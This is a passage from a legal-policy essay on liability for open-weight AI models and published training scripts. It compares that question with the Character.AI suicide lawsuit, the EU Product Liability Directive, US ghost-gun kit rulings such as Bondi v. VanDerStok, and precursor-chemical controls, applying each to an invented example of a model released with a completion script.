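In May 2025 the court allowed the claim to proceed. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, lists the allegations the court relied on, including that Google had originally built the underlying model, contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and substantially participated in integrating its models. Garcia also alleged that this integration gave the chatbots the humanlike qualities that made the app defective, according to Sayidali's *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*.

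At this stage the court had to treat the allegations as true, so it decided only that they would support a claim if Garcia could prove them. Google denied them. Its spokesperson told Law360 that the company had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

No court decided who was right. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a filing on 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had settled with all the defendants. JURIST reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Other families' cases settled too. *Garcia* can therefore help a lawyer resist an early dismissal, but it is little guide to who would win at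 trial.

The ruling also involved different facts from the invented example. Google allegedly provided the original technology, the computing power and continuing support to a company it knew well. The developer in the example did nothing for the user beyond publishing files. The hospital could use the ruling to argue that a language model can be a component, but it would have to rely on the script to show that the developer participated.

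Sayidali concludes that AI suppliers should make sure that their component is safe before and after integration, and that the larger system is safe too. This is sensible advice for companies that build products together, but imposing it as a legal duty on every supplier would bring back the burden of inspection that section 5 removes. It could also discourage cooperation, because working closely with a customer can make the product safer but is also evidence of participation. A developer that publishes its weights and never speaks to a user leaves much less of that evidence.

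The court also had to decide whether a chatbot app is a product. It separated the app from the ideas expressed in conversations, much as courts separate a printed book from its contents. Garcia could sue over design features such as the lack of age checks, but not over the ideas. It is less clear how this would apply to model weights without an app. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the areas where product liability has limited scope, and argues that courts should rely mainly on negligence for advanced AI.

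Negligence would suit the hospital's case better in one respect, because a court could examine the developer's whole decision to publish the model and script without first deciding which file was the product. But Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. If the developer in the example had run its script on the full-sized model and found a dangerous ability, the hospital would have had much better evidence against the developer. Courts could reduce this problem by treating the failure to run an affordable test as careless in itself.

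### Five factors for AI supply chains

In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), Botero Arcila draws on the cases about parts and raw materials. She proposes that courts consider five factors when several parties have contributed to an AI system: their relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the context in which the system is used, whether suppliers should have foreseen specific uses and risks, and how much each party participated in the harmful outcome.

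The invented example is useful for testing these factors, especially when compared with the case of a user who downloads the same model and devises a new training method alone.

| Factor | User runs the developer's script | User devises the training alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Developer knows far more | User may know more about the new ability |
| Best stage for safety measures | Before release, when the developer can test the finished model | Partly before release, mostly during the new training |
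| Context of use | User knows it, developer doesn't | User knows it, developer doesn't |
| Foreseeability | Developer foresaw the training, perhaps not the attack | Developer could foresee it only in general terms |
| Participation | Developer designed the training, user ran it | Almost entirely the user |

The factors separate the two cases well, whereas the EU's one-third test and the American operation counts treat the two users identically if they add the same amount of compute. The table also shows why the developer deserves more responsibility when it has published a complete recipe.

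The factors are hard to apply when they conflict. If the user who ran the script then attacked the hospital, the developer had more expertise and a better opportunity to test, but the user chose the target and committed the crime. Botero Arcila's factors have no fixed weights, so one judge could hold the developer liable and another might not. A jury could divide the fault by percentages, as one did in *Webb*, but a developer deciding whether to publish a script needs some idea of its liability in advance, so the factors are better used to justify a clear rule than to replace one.

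A rule based on them might make a developer responsible for the foreseeable dangers of any training run it designed for its own model and published, but not for runs that others devised. This would still leave hard cases, such as a user who changes a few settings in the script. But it would give developers a practical choice between testing the finished model and leaving the recipe out of the release.

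### The EU's new product liability rules

EU legislation has settled some of the questions that *Garcia* left open. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly includes software, and its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

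However, the preamble excludes information and mere source code. A court would probably treat a working model as software, but a published dataset looks more like information, and the developer could argue that a training script is only source code. The directive does cover digital files that direct a machine to make a physical object, such as a design for a 3D printer. A training script similarly directs a machine to make a model, but a model is not a physical object.

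Under the directive, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product if the component made that product defective. The component maker can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the product's design or from the product manufacturer's instructions. This defence suits a supplier that builds parts to order. The developer in the example could hardly use it, because the developer wrote the instructions and the user followed them. Unlike section 5, the directive has no separate rule for the maker of a sound component who helped design a defective product.

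The rules on modification may matter more. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available on the market or puts it into service, becomes its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. There is no minimum amount of compute, so a user who used 0.1% of a model's original compute to teach it to break into networks could be a manufacturer for liability purposes without being a provider under the AI Act.

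The directive's definition of a manufacturer's control includes third-party modifications that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. An open licence authorises everyone to modify the model, so on a literal reading every modification might stay within the developer's control. The developer would then lose the usual defence that the defect arose after it placed the product on the market.

That would be a harsh result for a developer that knew nothing about the modification. The preamble points towards a narrower reading, at least for added components, because a manufacturer does not consent merely by making an addition technically possible or by failing to forbid it. Publishing a script for a specific training run goes well beyond either, so a court could reasonably find that the developer consented to that run but not to everything else the licence allowed. This would lead to much the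 same division as the rule that Botero Arcila's factors suggest.

A developer may avoid all of this through the exemption for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university or non-profit group that publishes a model for research would usually qualify. A company would not qualify if it charges for the model, or if it supplies the model in return for personal data that it uses for purposes other than security or compatibility. The outcome is less certain when a company gives a model away to attract customers for its paid services. If another company builds an exempt model into a commercial product, that company, not the original developer, is liable for defects in the model.

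The user may also escape this liability. Someone who finishes the model and keeps it for private use has not supplied it to anyone, and someone who republishes it as a hobby can probably claim the open-source exemption. Ordinary national law on carelessness and deliberate harm still applies to both.

The hospital could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can, and the directive does not cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, such as the hospital's servers. An injured patient could claim for physical harm or medically recognised psychological harm, but would have to prove a defect. Courts can presume a defect if the manufacturer broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm, and the patient might argue that the AI Act's systemic-risk duties are such requirements. In the invented example, probably nobody owes those duties,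 so the patient could not rely on a breach of them to obtain the presumption.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and they have little freedom to change its main rules. If a country is late, a patient there cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Models placed on the market on or before 9 December 2026 remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software, so the date of release could decide a case. If the developer published its model in November 2026 and a company substantially modified and sold it in January 2027, the old rules would apply to the developer's version and the new ones to the company's.

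## Unfinished gun receivers and kits sold with tools

Unlike product liability, which determines who pays after someone gets hurt, American firearms law applies at the sale. It can treat an unfinished gun as a gun if the buyer could finish it easily, so the seller owes the same duties as any other gun dealer. A 2022 federal rule also lets the regulator consider the tools and instructions that come with an item when deciding whether it is a gun. This rule is the closest match in existing law to a rule about completion tools, but its legal position is shaky. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2025 without deciding whether the regulator may consider tools, and a Texas judge has since found it too vague to enforce against one company's products.

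### The part that counts as a gun

Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968 because it thought criminals could too easily get guns that police couldn't trace. Anyone in the business of making, importing or selling firearms must have a federal licence, keep sales records and check the backgrounds of private buyers. Makers and importers must also put a serial number on each firearm.

All these duties depend on what counts as a "firearm". The Supreme Court's decision in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) interprets the Act's definition, which covers any weapon that uses an explosive to fire a projectile, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The definition expressly includes starter guns, which normally fire blanks. It also includes silencers, destructive devices, and the frame or receiver of a weapon by itself.

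A gun's frame or receiver houses the firing mechanism. On an AR-15 rifle, the other parts attach to the lower receiver. This is the only part of the rifle that federal law treats as a firearm, and it normally carries the serial number, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Department of State*. People can buy the barrel and the magazine without a background check.

A 1938 statute covered "any part or parts" of a gun. Congress narrowed this in 1968, which spared sellers of minor parts a lot of paperwork but made it much more important to determine when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a receiver.

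### Selling just short of the line

For many years the regulator, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), answered that question by examining the object. A manufacturer could send in a sample, and the agency would compare it with a finished firearm of the same type. If the sample was too far from complete, the agency did not classify it as a firearm, and anyone could sell it without a licence, a serial number or a background check.

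Sellers therefore offered frames and receivers that were just short of finished enough to be regulated, often called "80%" receivers. Some sold them in kits with the other parts of the gun. In 1968 few people could afford the equipment and designs to make a reliable gun at home, but 3D printing and stronger plastics have since made it practical. Hobbyists enjoy building the kits. Criminals like them because the finished gun has no serial number and the seller has no record of the buyer, so police call these guns "ghost guns".

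The old test had the same weakness as a compute threshold. It measured how much work the manufacturer had done, but the danger depends at least as much on how much work remains for the buyer. A receiver seller could stop at the permitted stage and include a jig, which shows the buyer where to work on the part and holds the tool in position. The developer in the invented example does much the same by supplying a script. ATF did not consider jigs or instructions. As late as January 2021, it told a court that the fact that someone could readily turn an unfinished receiver into a firearm did not make it one.

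### Eight factors and the contents of the box

ATF reversed itself the following year. Its *Definition of “Frame or Receiver” and Identification of Firearms* (2022) covers kits that a person can readily turn into a working gun, and partially complete frames and receivers that a person can readily finish. The agency considers eight factors to decide what "readily" means. The last column of the table applies them to the script in the EU version of the invented example.

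| Factor | What the agency considers | The script in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long it takes to finish the item | About two months on 1,000 rented chips |
| Ease | How difficult the work is | Mostly automatic, if the script works at full size |
| Expertise | What knowledge and skill it takes | Enough to manage a large training run, not to design one |
| Equipment | What tools it takes | Specialised chips, which the user can rent |
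| Parts availability | Whether the item needs other parts, and how easy they are to get | None, because the developer supplies the data and code |
| Expense | What it costs | About $3.5 million |
| Scope | How much of the item must change | Potentially every parameter, for 22% more compute |
| Feasibility | Whether the work might ruin the item | Little risk, because the user can keep a copy of the original |

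The factors have no fixed weights, and the agency may consider others. Most favour treating the example model as already finished, but the expense weighs strongly against it. A company might be able to "readily" convert the model for $3.5 million, but a hobbyist could not. The case for treating the model as finished is clearer if a script adds a dangerous capability with 0.1% of the original compute, because that run would cost about $16,000 and take less than three days on 100 chips. A "readily converted" test would therefore cover the cheap modifications that the EU's one-third test misses, but it might not cover some expensive ones that the EU's test includes.

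The rule counts an unfinished item as a receiver only if it is "clearly identifiable as an unfinished component part of a weapon". A block of metal or a tank of liquid plastic does not qualify, however easily a skilled machinist could make it into a receiver.

The same paragraph allows ATF, when it classifies an item, to consider any "templates, jigs, molds, equipment, tools, instructions, guides, or marketing materials" that come with it or that the seller otherwise makes available to the buyer. In September 2022 the agency sent dealers an open letter with pictures of two equally unfinished receivers, one by itself and one with a jig and tools. Only the second was a firearm under the rule.

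In the invented example, the dataset, the script and the instructions all fit this list. The phrase "otherwise made available" would also make it hard for a seller to avoid the rule by selling the jig separately or putting the instructions on its website. An AI developer that uploaded its model and script to different sites would face much the same difficulty.

If an unrelated company sells a jig that fits the receiver, the provision does not cover it, because the receiver's seller has not made it available. But outside help can still count under the eight factors, since it makes the receiver easier to finish. In ATF's test of one kit, the tester followed instructions from public YouTube videos. So a seller cannot fully control whether its product is a firearm, and a product that was hard to finish when it went on sale may become easy to finish later.

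This problem would be worse for open-weight models, because training methods improve quickly and the developer can't withdraw a model that has become easier to finish. A fair version of the rule would judge the model by the methods available on its release date, perhaps allowing for improvements the developer should have expected. It would also give little weight to general training software, which anyone can already download, and more to a dataset or training environment made for that model.

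The gun rule puts nearly all the responsibility on the seller. ATF still lets people make detectable firearms for personal use, and the guns generally don't need a serial number unless the maker is in the business of making them, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic ...* (2026). Someone who completes a kit for personal use therefore takes on few duties, while the company that sold it has all the duties of a gun dealer. Under the EU's guidelines and the California statute, by contrast, any new duties are more likely to fall on the person who makes the last change.

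### Bondi v. VanDerStok

Gun manufacturers, home gunsmiths and others sued before the rule took effect. They argued that the Gun Control Act did not cover any kits or unfinished receivers, so ATF could not regulate them. A Texas district court agreed and set the rule aside in 2023. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, largely upheld that decision. It reasoned that even the most complete kit could not be a "weapon" and that an unfinished frame could not be a "frame".

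The Supreme Court reversed this in March 2025 by seven votes to two. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, examined one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained every part of a semi-automatic pistol. An ATF tester who had never seen such a kit built the gun in 21 minutes with common tools.

Gorsuch first had to show that the unassembled kit was a "weapon". He relied partly on how people use words for things that humans make, which linguists call artefact nouns. These words usually describe an object by its intended function, so people sometimes use them before the object is finished. A writer might ask a friend to read her new novel when she has only a draft, and someone back from IKEA might talk about his new table while it is still in the box. Similarly, a rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon. The purpose of the Polymer80 kit was equally obvious, partly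 because it was named "Buy Build Shoot".

The Act's wording also supported him. It classes a starter gun as a weapon, although it can't fire a bullet until someone modifies it. The words "designed to" and "readily be converted" would have little purpose if the Act covered only guns that already worked.

Gorsuch also used the starter gun to measure "readily". A court had found in an earlier case that a person with no specialised knowledge could convert one in less than an hour with an ordinary power tool. Since Congress had named starter guns in the statute, that much work had to count as "readily", and the kit needed no more. An AI statute could clarify a vague term in the same way by describing a reference case, such as a fine-tuning run of a stated cost by a small team with no special expertise, and covering any model that takes no more effort to finish.

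The Court used similar reasoning for unfinished frames. It considered a frame that a novice could complete within minutes, and noted that the Act requires serial numbers on the "frame or receiver" of even some incomplete weapons. ATF had regulated some unfinished frames for decades. The challengers' lawyer conceded that they did not object to that practice, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that only a finished frame could count.

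Gorsuch thought the challengers' best argument came from other parts of the firearms laws. Congress had expressly covered any "combination of parts" that people could use to make a silencer or a destructive device, but it had not used those words for ordinary guns. He accepted that the provision on guns was narrower, and ATF conceded that it couldn't regulate separate triggers or barrels, but he did not think the provision excluded every kit.

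A released AI model is more like a starter gun than the Polymer80 kit. People buy a pistol kit only to have a pistol, whereas a model just below a threshold is already useful as released. A starter gun also works as sold, and the law covers it because people can easily convert it into a working firearm. But Congress had to name starter guns in the statute, and a court would probably not read the word "model" to include what a model might become. A legislature that wants to cover models that users can easily carry over a threshold should therefore say so in the statute.

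### What the Court left open

The decision was narrower than the vote suggests. The challengers had brought what the lower courts called a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as a whole rather than its use against a particular product, so the Court needed only to find that the Act covered some kits and some unfinished frames. Gorsuch compared the remaining difficulty to the puzzle of a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time and at some point stops being a heap, though nobody can say exactly when. Some kits need so much more time, skill or equipment to finish that they no longer count as weapons, and the Court left those for later cases.

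The Court also left open whether ATF should consider jigs, tools and instructions when it classifies a receiver, which is the question that matters most for completion tools. The challengers objected that it should not, and Gorsuch replied that if this was a problem at all, it was "one for another day".

Justice Thomas, in dissent, would have ruled against the agency. He argued that a jig never becomes part of a gun, so packing one with a piece of metal can't change what that metal is. This is a good argument about the word "receiver", but it is less persuasive about what the law should be, because the Act exists to keep guns from certain buyers, and a buyer with the jig is much closer to having a gun. A new AI statute could avoid the dispute by making the duty depend expressly on what the developer supplies with the model.

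Thomas also objected that the phrase "readily be converted" appears in the Act's clause about weapons but not in its clause about frames and receivers, and courts usually assume that Congress leaves words out on purpose. He feared the consequences for owners of the AR-15, a popular semi-automatic rifle, because another law bans machine guns and their receivers. If a receiver already counts as whatever someone could convert it into, the government might claim that every AR-15 contains a machine-gun receiver. The majority answered that the two statutes differ, and it relied on the government's assurance that AR-15 receivers are not machine-gun receivers.

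He thought any remaining doubt should favour the defendant, as it did in a 1992 case about a manufacturer that sold a pistol with a conversion kit. Buyers could use the two to make a short-barrelled rifle, which the law taxed. The Court found the statute ambiguous and ruled for the manufacturer. An AI developer facing criminal charges over a model and a script would cite that case.

Justice Alito agreed that the Act covered the two nearly finished products the majority had chosen. He dissented because he doubted that a few clear examples should be enough to uphold a regulation, and because the parties had barely argued the point. Justice Thomas similarly objected that if courts uphold an agency's definition whenever it overlaps with the statute, the agency can add almost anything to the definition.

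Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but worried about people who break the law without realising it, because the line between a regulated kit and an unregulated one is unclear and violations can lead to prison. The government must prove that a defendant who broke the rules on licences, records or serial numbers did so "willfully", meaning that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. For background checks, it must prove only that the defendant knew the relevant facts. A seller could therefore commit a crime by selling a kit without a background check, even if the seller honestly believed the kit was unregulated. The government had told the Court that it would probably not prosecute such a person, and Kavanaugh expected it to keep to that position.

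Justice Sotomayor was less sympathetic, writing that companies in the gun trade already knew the Act and that a company in doubt could send its product to ATF for a ruling. She added that a failure to ask might suggest wilfulness. Both justices make reasonable points, and Sotomayor's suggests a practical arrangement for AI. A developer whose model is close to a threshold could ask the regulator to classify the model and its completion tools together before release.

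### The rule since 2025

The Fifth Circuit sent the case back to the district court on 1 May 2025. The next important ruling came in a separate lawsuit by Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes gun designs and sells unfinished parts, and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. On 17 August 2026 Judge Reed O'Connor held that the rule's two central definitions were unconstitutional. He had set the rule aside in 2023.

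The ruling held in part that the definitions were too vague. They don't specify how much each of the eight factors matters or how easy the work has to be, and O'Connor wrote that the test came down to "guesswork and intuition", as quoted in The Firearm Blog's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*. He also found "clearly identifiable" too vague. A maker has to guess at what point between a block of metal and a finished gun the object becomes subject to federal law.

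This criticism has some force, but the word "readily" has been in the Act since 1968. A list of eight factors is more informative than the word alone, even if it doesn't produce a number. The older approach gave sellers more certainty, which they used to design products that fell just short of what the rules covered. AI regulators have a similar choice. With a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, developers know exactly where to stop. A test of how easily others can finish the model is harder to evade, though it is also harder to comply with.

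O'Connor also held that the rule violated the Second Amendment right to bear arms, because it restricted access to the parts people need to make or repair their own guns. The government had cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder as precedents, but O'Connor replied that those laws were meant to prevent accidents, not to trace guns or keep them from certain buyers. This part of the ruling has no obvious equivalent for AI models.

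Schwaar (2026), in *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means for New York's 3D Printer Gun Blocking Law*, explains that the injunction protects only Defense Distributed, the foundation and its members, and covers only a few named Defense Distributed products. The ruling does not affect state laws on kits and unfinished receivers. For other sellers, the 2022 rule remained in force, and the government was still defending it under a new administration. But O'Connor rejected the definition of frames and receivers that contains the provision on tools, and his is the only court to have ruled on it since the Supreme Court's decision.

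A more serious threat may come from a criminal case about ordinary gun dealing. In *United States v. Deare*, decided on 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that the Second Amendment covers the sale of firearms. It told the trial court to reconsider whether the federal licensing and record-keeping requirements are constitutional, but did not strike them down. If another court eventually does, it will matter much less whether a kit is a firearm, because that classification will carry fewer duties.

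### Whether the rule reduced untraceable guns

American police sent about 1,600 ghost guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. ATF counted about 45,240 suspected homemade guns recovered from potential crime scenes between 2016 and 2021, so a large share of them probably turned up in 2021. The government told the Supreme Court that its efforts to trace such guns had been "almost entirely futile".

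These figures are good evidence that the old test had stopped working, though some of the rise may reflect police officers learning to recognise and report the guns. Both counts end before the new rule began, so they cannot show whether the new test works.

Later counts would also be hard to interpret. Kits sold before 2022 are still in circulation, and a gun can turn up at a crime scene years after its sale. The courts left the rule's future in doubt from 2023 to 2025, so some sellers may have waited before changing their products. States have their own laws on kits, which makes it harder to separate the federal rule's effect. And if sellers complied by adding serial numbers, the number of untraceable guns would fall even if criminals used just as many kits. The Congressional Research Service's *Privately Made and Unmarked Firearms* lists the rule's stated goals as marking, record-keeping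 and traceability, so the rule would have succeeded by that standard, but an AI regulator would learn little about whether such a rule prevents harm.

People can also respond by printing the part at home. Schwaar reports that New York is implementing a law that requires 3D printers to block gun parts, and that California is considering a similar one. These laws make the equipment maker responsible for the blocking, much as some AI proposals would make cloud companies check what customers do with rented chips. She points out that New York's approach relies on software to recognise a gun part when the courts can't agree on what one is. A cloud company could count operations more easily, but it would have as much trouble recognising a dangerous capability.

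### Publishing designs without selling anything

The kit rule depends on someone selling a product. Defense Distributed also publishes computer files that someone with a 3D printer can use to make a working single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number, so the company doesn't need to ship anything. Publishing files is more like an open-weight release than selling a kit is, because the publisher never meets the user and can't recall the files.

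Governments have tried for years to stop the company. The federal government agreed in a 2018 settlement to let it publish its designs, but a judge declared the settlement illegal the following year. New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company in July 2018 to stop publishing files for the state's residents, according to Courthouse News Service's *Third Circuit backs New Jersey’s crackdown on 3D-printed gun code* (2026). The state then made it a crime to distribute such code or instructions to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). The company and the Second Amendment Foundation sued, arguing mainly that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects the files.

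The plaintiffs lost in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, held that code can be protected as speech, depending on how expressive it is. The company had not supplied enough facts to show that its gun files were expressive.

Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, from a gun-control group, argues that the Third Circuit's decision confirms that states may restrict files for unlicensed gun-making. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that it also improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, if judges find the code expressive enough. Bloomberg Law's reading fits the court's reasoning better, since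 a publisher with better evidence about what its code communicates might win the next case.

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) ask the Supreme Court whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates something, or only code that shows additional signs of expression. They argue that the federal appeals courts now disagree on this. Josh C notes in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* that the petition, filed on 10 August, is only a request for review. A refusal would leave the New Jersey ruling in place without making it law for the rest of the country.

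Under the Third Circuit's approach, a court might treat the parts of the release in the invented example differently. The written instructions have the strongest claim to protection, because they explain something to a reader in ordinary language. Programmers can read the script and learn from it, but its main use is to make computers do a job. The weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads, although a developer could argue that researchers study them and that the model's outputs are expressive. A law that banned only the instructions would therefore be the easiest to challenge, and would achieve the least if the script worked without them.

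Even if a court ruled that all three were speech, the government could still regulate them if it had a strong enough reason and restricted no more than necessary. A duty to test the finished model before publishing the script would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing. New Jersey's law falls between the two, since it lets people share the files only with licensed manufacturers, who have already identified themselves to the authorities. An AI law could similarly let a developer publish its model openly but limit the most powerful completion tools to users whose identity and purpose the developer had checked. That limit would fail once one of those users passed the tools on.

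## Precursor chemicals: listing, record-keeping and knowledge of the buyer

A precursor is a lawful chemical that governments regulate because people can make it into a prohibited one. The gun-kit rule depends on how nearly finished an item is, but American precursor law depends more on who is buying. Sellers must identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious orders, and they can go to prison for supplying someone they have good reason to think is making drugs. Studies have found that such controls sometimes cut a drug's supply sharply, though usually only for months or a few years. The controls rely on sellers who know their customers and deal with them repeatedly. A company that rents out computing power has such customers, but a developer that publishes its weights does not.

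### Two lists and a quantity

The U.S. Code divides the regulated chemicals into two lists. List I contains chemicals that are important for making an illegal drug, such as ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, ingredients of ordinary medicines that people also use to make methamphetamine. List II contains other chemicals that people use to make illegal drugs, including common solvents such as acetone. The Drug Enforcement Administration's summary, *Chemical Control Program*, puts the total at 47. Companies that distribute, import or export List I chemicals must register with the agency, which can turn them down. Companies that handle only List II chemicals don't have to register but share most of the other duties.

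Those duties often begin at a threshold quantity. For acetone sold within the United States, the threshold is 50 gallons in total per customer per calendar month. Some List I chemicals have no threshold, so the duties apply to every sale. Federal regulations (eCFR) require importers to file a declaration at least 15 days before customs releases a shipment that reaches the threshold, and to give its final destination.

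People can evade a quantity threshold in much the same way as a compute threshold. To deal with this, Congress made it a crime to split up a delivery or create a chemical mixture in order to avoid the record-keeping and reporting requirements. An equivalent law for AI would forbid a developer to stop training at 9 × 10^24 operations and publish a script for the rest in order to stay below a threshold of 10^25. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that purpose if the developer said it had run out of money or wanted to release the model sooner. They would have an easier case against a user who divided one training run among five cloud companies so that none of them noticed its size.

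### Finding out who the buyer is

The U.S. Code's *Regulation of listed chemicals and certain machines* contains the main duties. In a regulated sale, the seller must identify the buyer, who must show proof of identity. The seller must record the date, the parties, the quantity and form of the chemical, and the method of transfer, and keep the record for two years. Government officials can inspect and copy these records.

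The seller must also report unusual losses from its stock and any sale that involves an extraordinary quantity, an uncommon method of payment or delivery, or anything else it believes may point to illegal use. What counts as "extraordinary" depends on the trade and the customer, and DEA's *Chemical Handlers Manual* (2004) has a section to help sellers recognise suspicious orders. If the government gives a seller the description of a particular person, the seller may not complete a sale to that person without approval.

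Shops must follow stricter rules for medicines that contain ephedrine, pseudoephedrine or a third, similar ingredient. They must keep the products behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check photo identification and have the customer sign a logbook. No customer may buy more than 3.6 grams of the active ingredient in a day. Mail-order sellers must confirm the buyer's identity before shipping and may sell each customer no more than 7.5 grams in 30 days.

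Nearly everyone who signs these logbooks has a cold. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements*, a case study from Western Australia, notes that the usual substitute is a less effective decongestant, so barriers to buying pseudoephedrine can leave patients who need it worse off. Identity checks on completion tools would put a similar burden on students and researchers, though filling in a form is less of a burden than losing access.

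### What the seller had reason to believe

The recording and reporting duties apply even to a seller who suspects nothing. It is a separate crime to distribute a listed chemical "knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe" that somebody will use it to make an illegal drug. The maximum sentence is 20 years for a List I chemical and 10 years for a List II chemical.

Federal appeals courts disagree about how much "reasonable cause" requires. The Tenth Circuit has required something close to actual knowledge, while the Ninth Circuit asks what a reasonable person would have believed on the facts the defendant knew. Under either test, the defendant must have known something about the buyer, which is why the identity checks matter. A wholesaler whose records show a corner shop ordering enough cold tablets for a city can't easily claim to have suspected nothing. If wholesalers could take anonymous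 orders, they would seldom have reasonable cause to believe anything about a particular customer, so careless wholesalers would be the hardest to convict.

The developer in the invented example is in the same position as that anonymous wholesaler. It may be almost certain that somebody will run its script but have no reason to suspect any individual who downloads it. A court would have to decide whether near-certainty about the public as a whole is enough. The chemical law gives little help, because each sale normally involves one batch and one buyer.

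An AI version of the offence would also need to specify what wrong the developer must have expected. Making methamphetamine is a crime, but carrying a model over a compute threshold is lawful and only creates duties. The offence would therefore have to name a further wrong, such as finishing a model and ignoring those duties, or using it for an attack. Naming the first would achieve little under the EU rule, because in the example probably nobody owes the duties.

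### Equipment and unlisted materials

Congress made it a crime in 1988 to supply certain equipment for making drugs. The original wording, reproduced by the customs-law website CustomsMobile, covered one type of laboratory flask, tableting machines, capsule-filling machines, gelatin capsules, and any equipment "specially designed or modified" to make a controlled substance, and it required the supplier to know about the illegal use. In 1993 Congress expanded the range of items and loosened the knowledge requirement. The current text, in the U.S. Code (2023), covers any equipment, chemical, product or material usable to make a controlled substance or a listed chemical, and applies to suppliers who know or have reasonable cause to believe that it will be used illegally.

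A company that sells an unlisted substitute has no record-keeping duties for that sale, but it still commits a crime if it has good reason to believe that the buyer will use it to make illegal drugs.

Sellers of tableting machines must report every sale, whatever its size, as well as record it and identify the buyer. Reporting every sale is practical because relatively few businesses need such a machine. It would be much less practical with software for training AI models, which huge numbers of people use every day.

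A script written for a particular model would fit the 1988 wording fairly well, because its author designed it to finish that model. General training software would fall only under the broader modern wording, and only if the supplier had reason to expect misuse. This distinction seems sensible. The equipment rule also differs from the gun rule's provision on tools, because a tableting machine doesn't change the legal status of the chemicals sold with it. The seller's knowledge is judged separately for each item.

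### When the ingredient counts as the drug

The government can go further and regulate an ingredient as strictly as the drug. To do this, it must designate the ingredient as an "immediate precursor", which has three requirements:

- It is the main compound that people use, or that manufacturers produce mainly for use, in making the drug.
- It is an immediate chemical intermediary in making the drug.
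- Controlling it is necessary to prevent or limit the drug's manufacture.

The government can put some precursor chemicals in the same legal category as the drug they are used to make, without the usual findings about how dangerous the chemicals are or how often people abuse them. The DEA did this in 2010 with a chemical used to make fentanyl.

Congress limited this power by barring the government from putting a substance in one of these categories solely because people can make an immediate precursor from it. Without this limit, the government could work backwards, one ingredient at a time, until it was regulating ordinary industrial chemicals as drugs.

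An AI regulator with a similar power could treat the model released at 9 × 10^24 operations as if it were already above 10^25, because it is only one training run away from the finished version. The same limit would stop the regulator from designating a model with 5 × 10^24 operations on the grounds that somebody could first train it up to 9 × 10^24. But an immediate precursor of fentanyl has few other uses, while people can use the released model to translate letters or write software. Strict control of the model would affect all of these people, and it would have to begin before release.

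### Unlisted substitutes and chemical families

Most countries have similar laws because of the 1988 UN Convention against illicit drug trafficking. Article 12 requires them to take measures to prevent the chemicals in Table I and Table II from being diverted from lawful trade to illicit drug makers. They must monitor international trade in these chemicals, and if an importing country has asked for advance notice, the exporting country must give it before a Table I chemical leaves. Article 13 covers materials and equipment in a single sentence and lets each country choose the measures it thinks appropriate.

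The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors compliance, runs an online system for the advance notices. Mishra (2026), citing the Board's latest annual report, writes that governments used the system to monitor more than 34,000 planned shipments. In March 2025, a notice enabled authorities to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor, enough to make an estimated 700 million to 1.6 billion doses. Countries had agreed to put this chemical under international control only a year earlier.

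Drug makers respond by switching to chemicals that are not on the lists. According to INCB's *Precursors* (2025), governments reported 147 different chemicals in more than 500 incidents over a year, and fewer than 15% of those chemicals were under international control. These figures count types of chemical, not tons, so a substitute that turned up once counts as much as one that traffickers use constantly. Still, the list is clearly incomplete. Some of the uncontrolled chemicals are "designer precursors", close relatives of a controlled chemical that manufacturers create to avoid the controls and that usually have no recognised lawful use.

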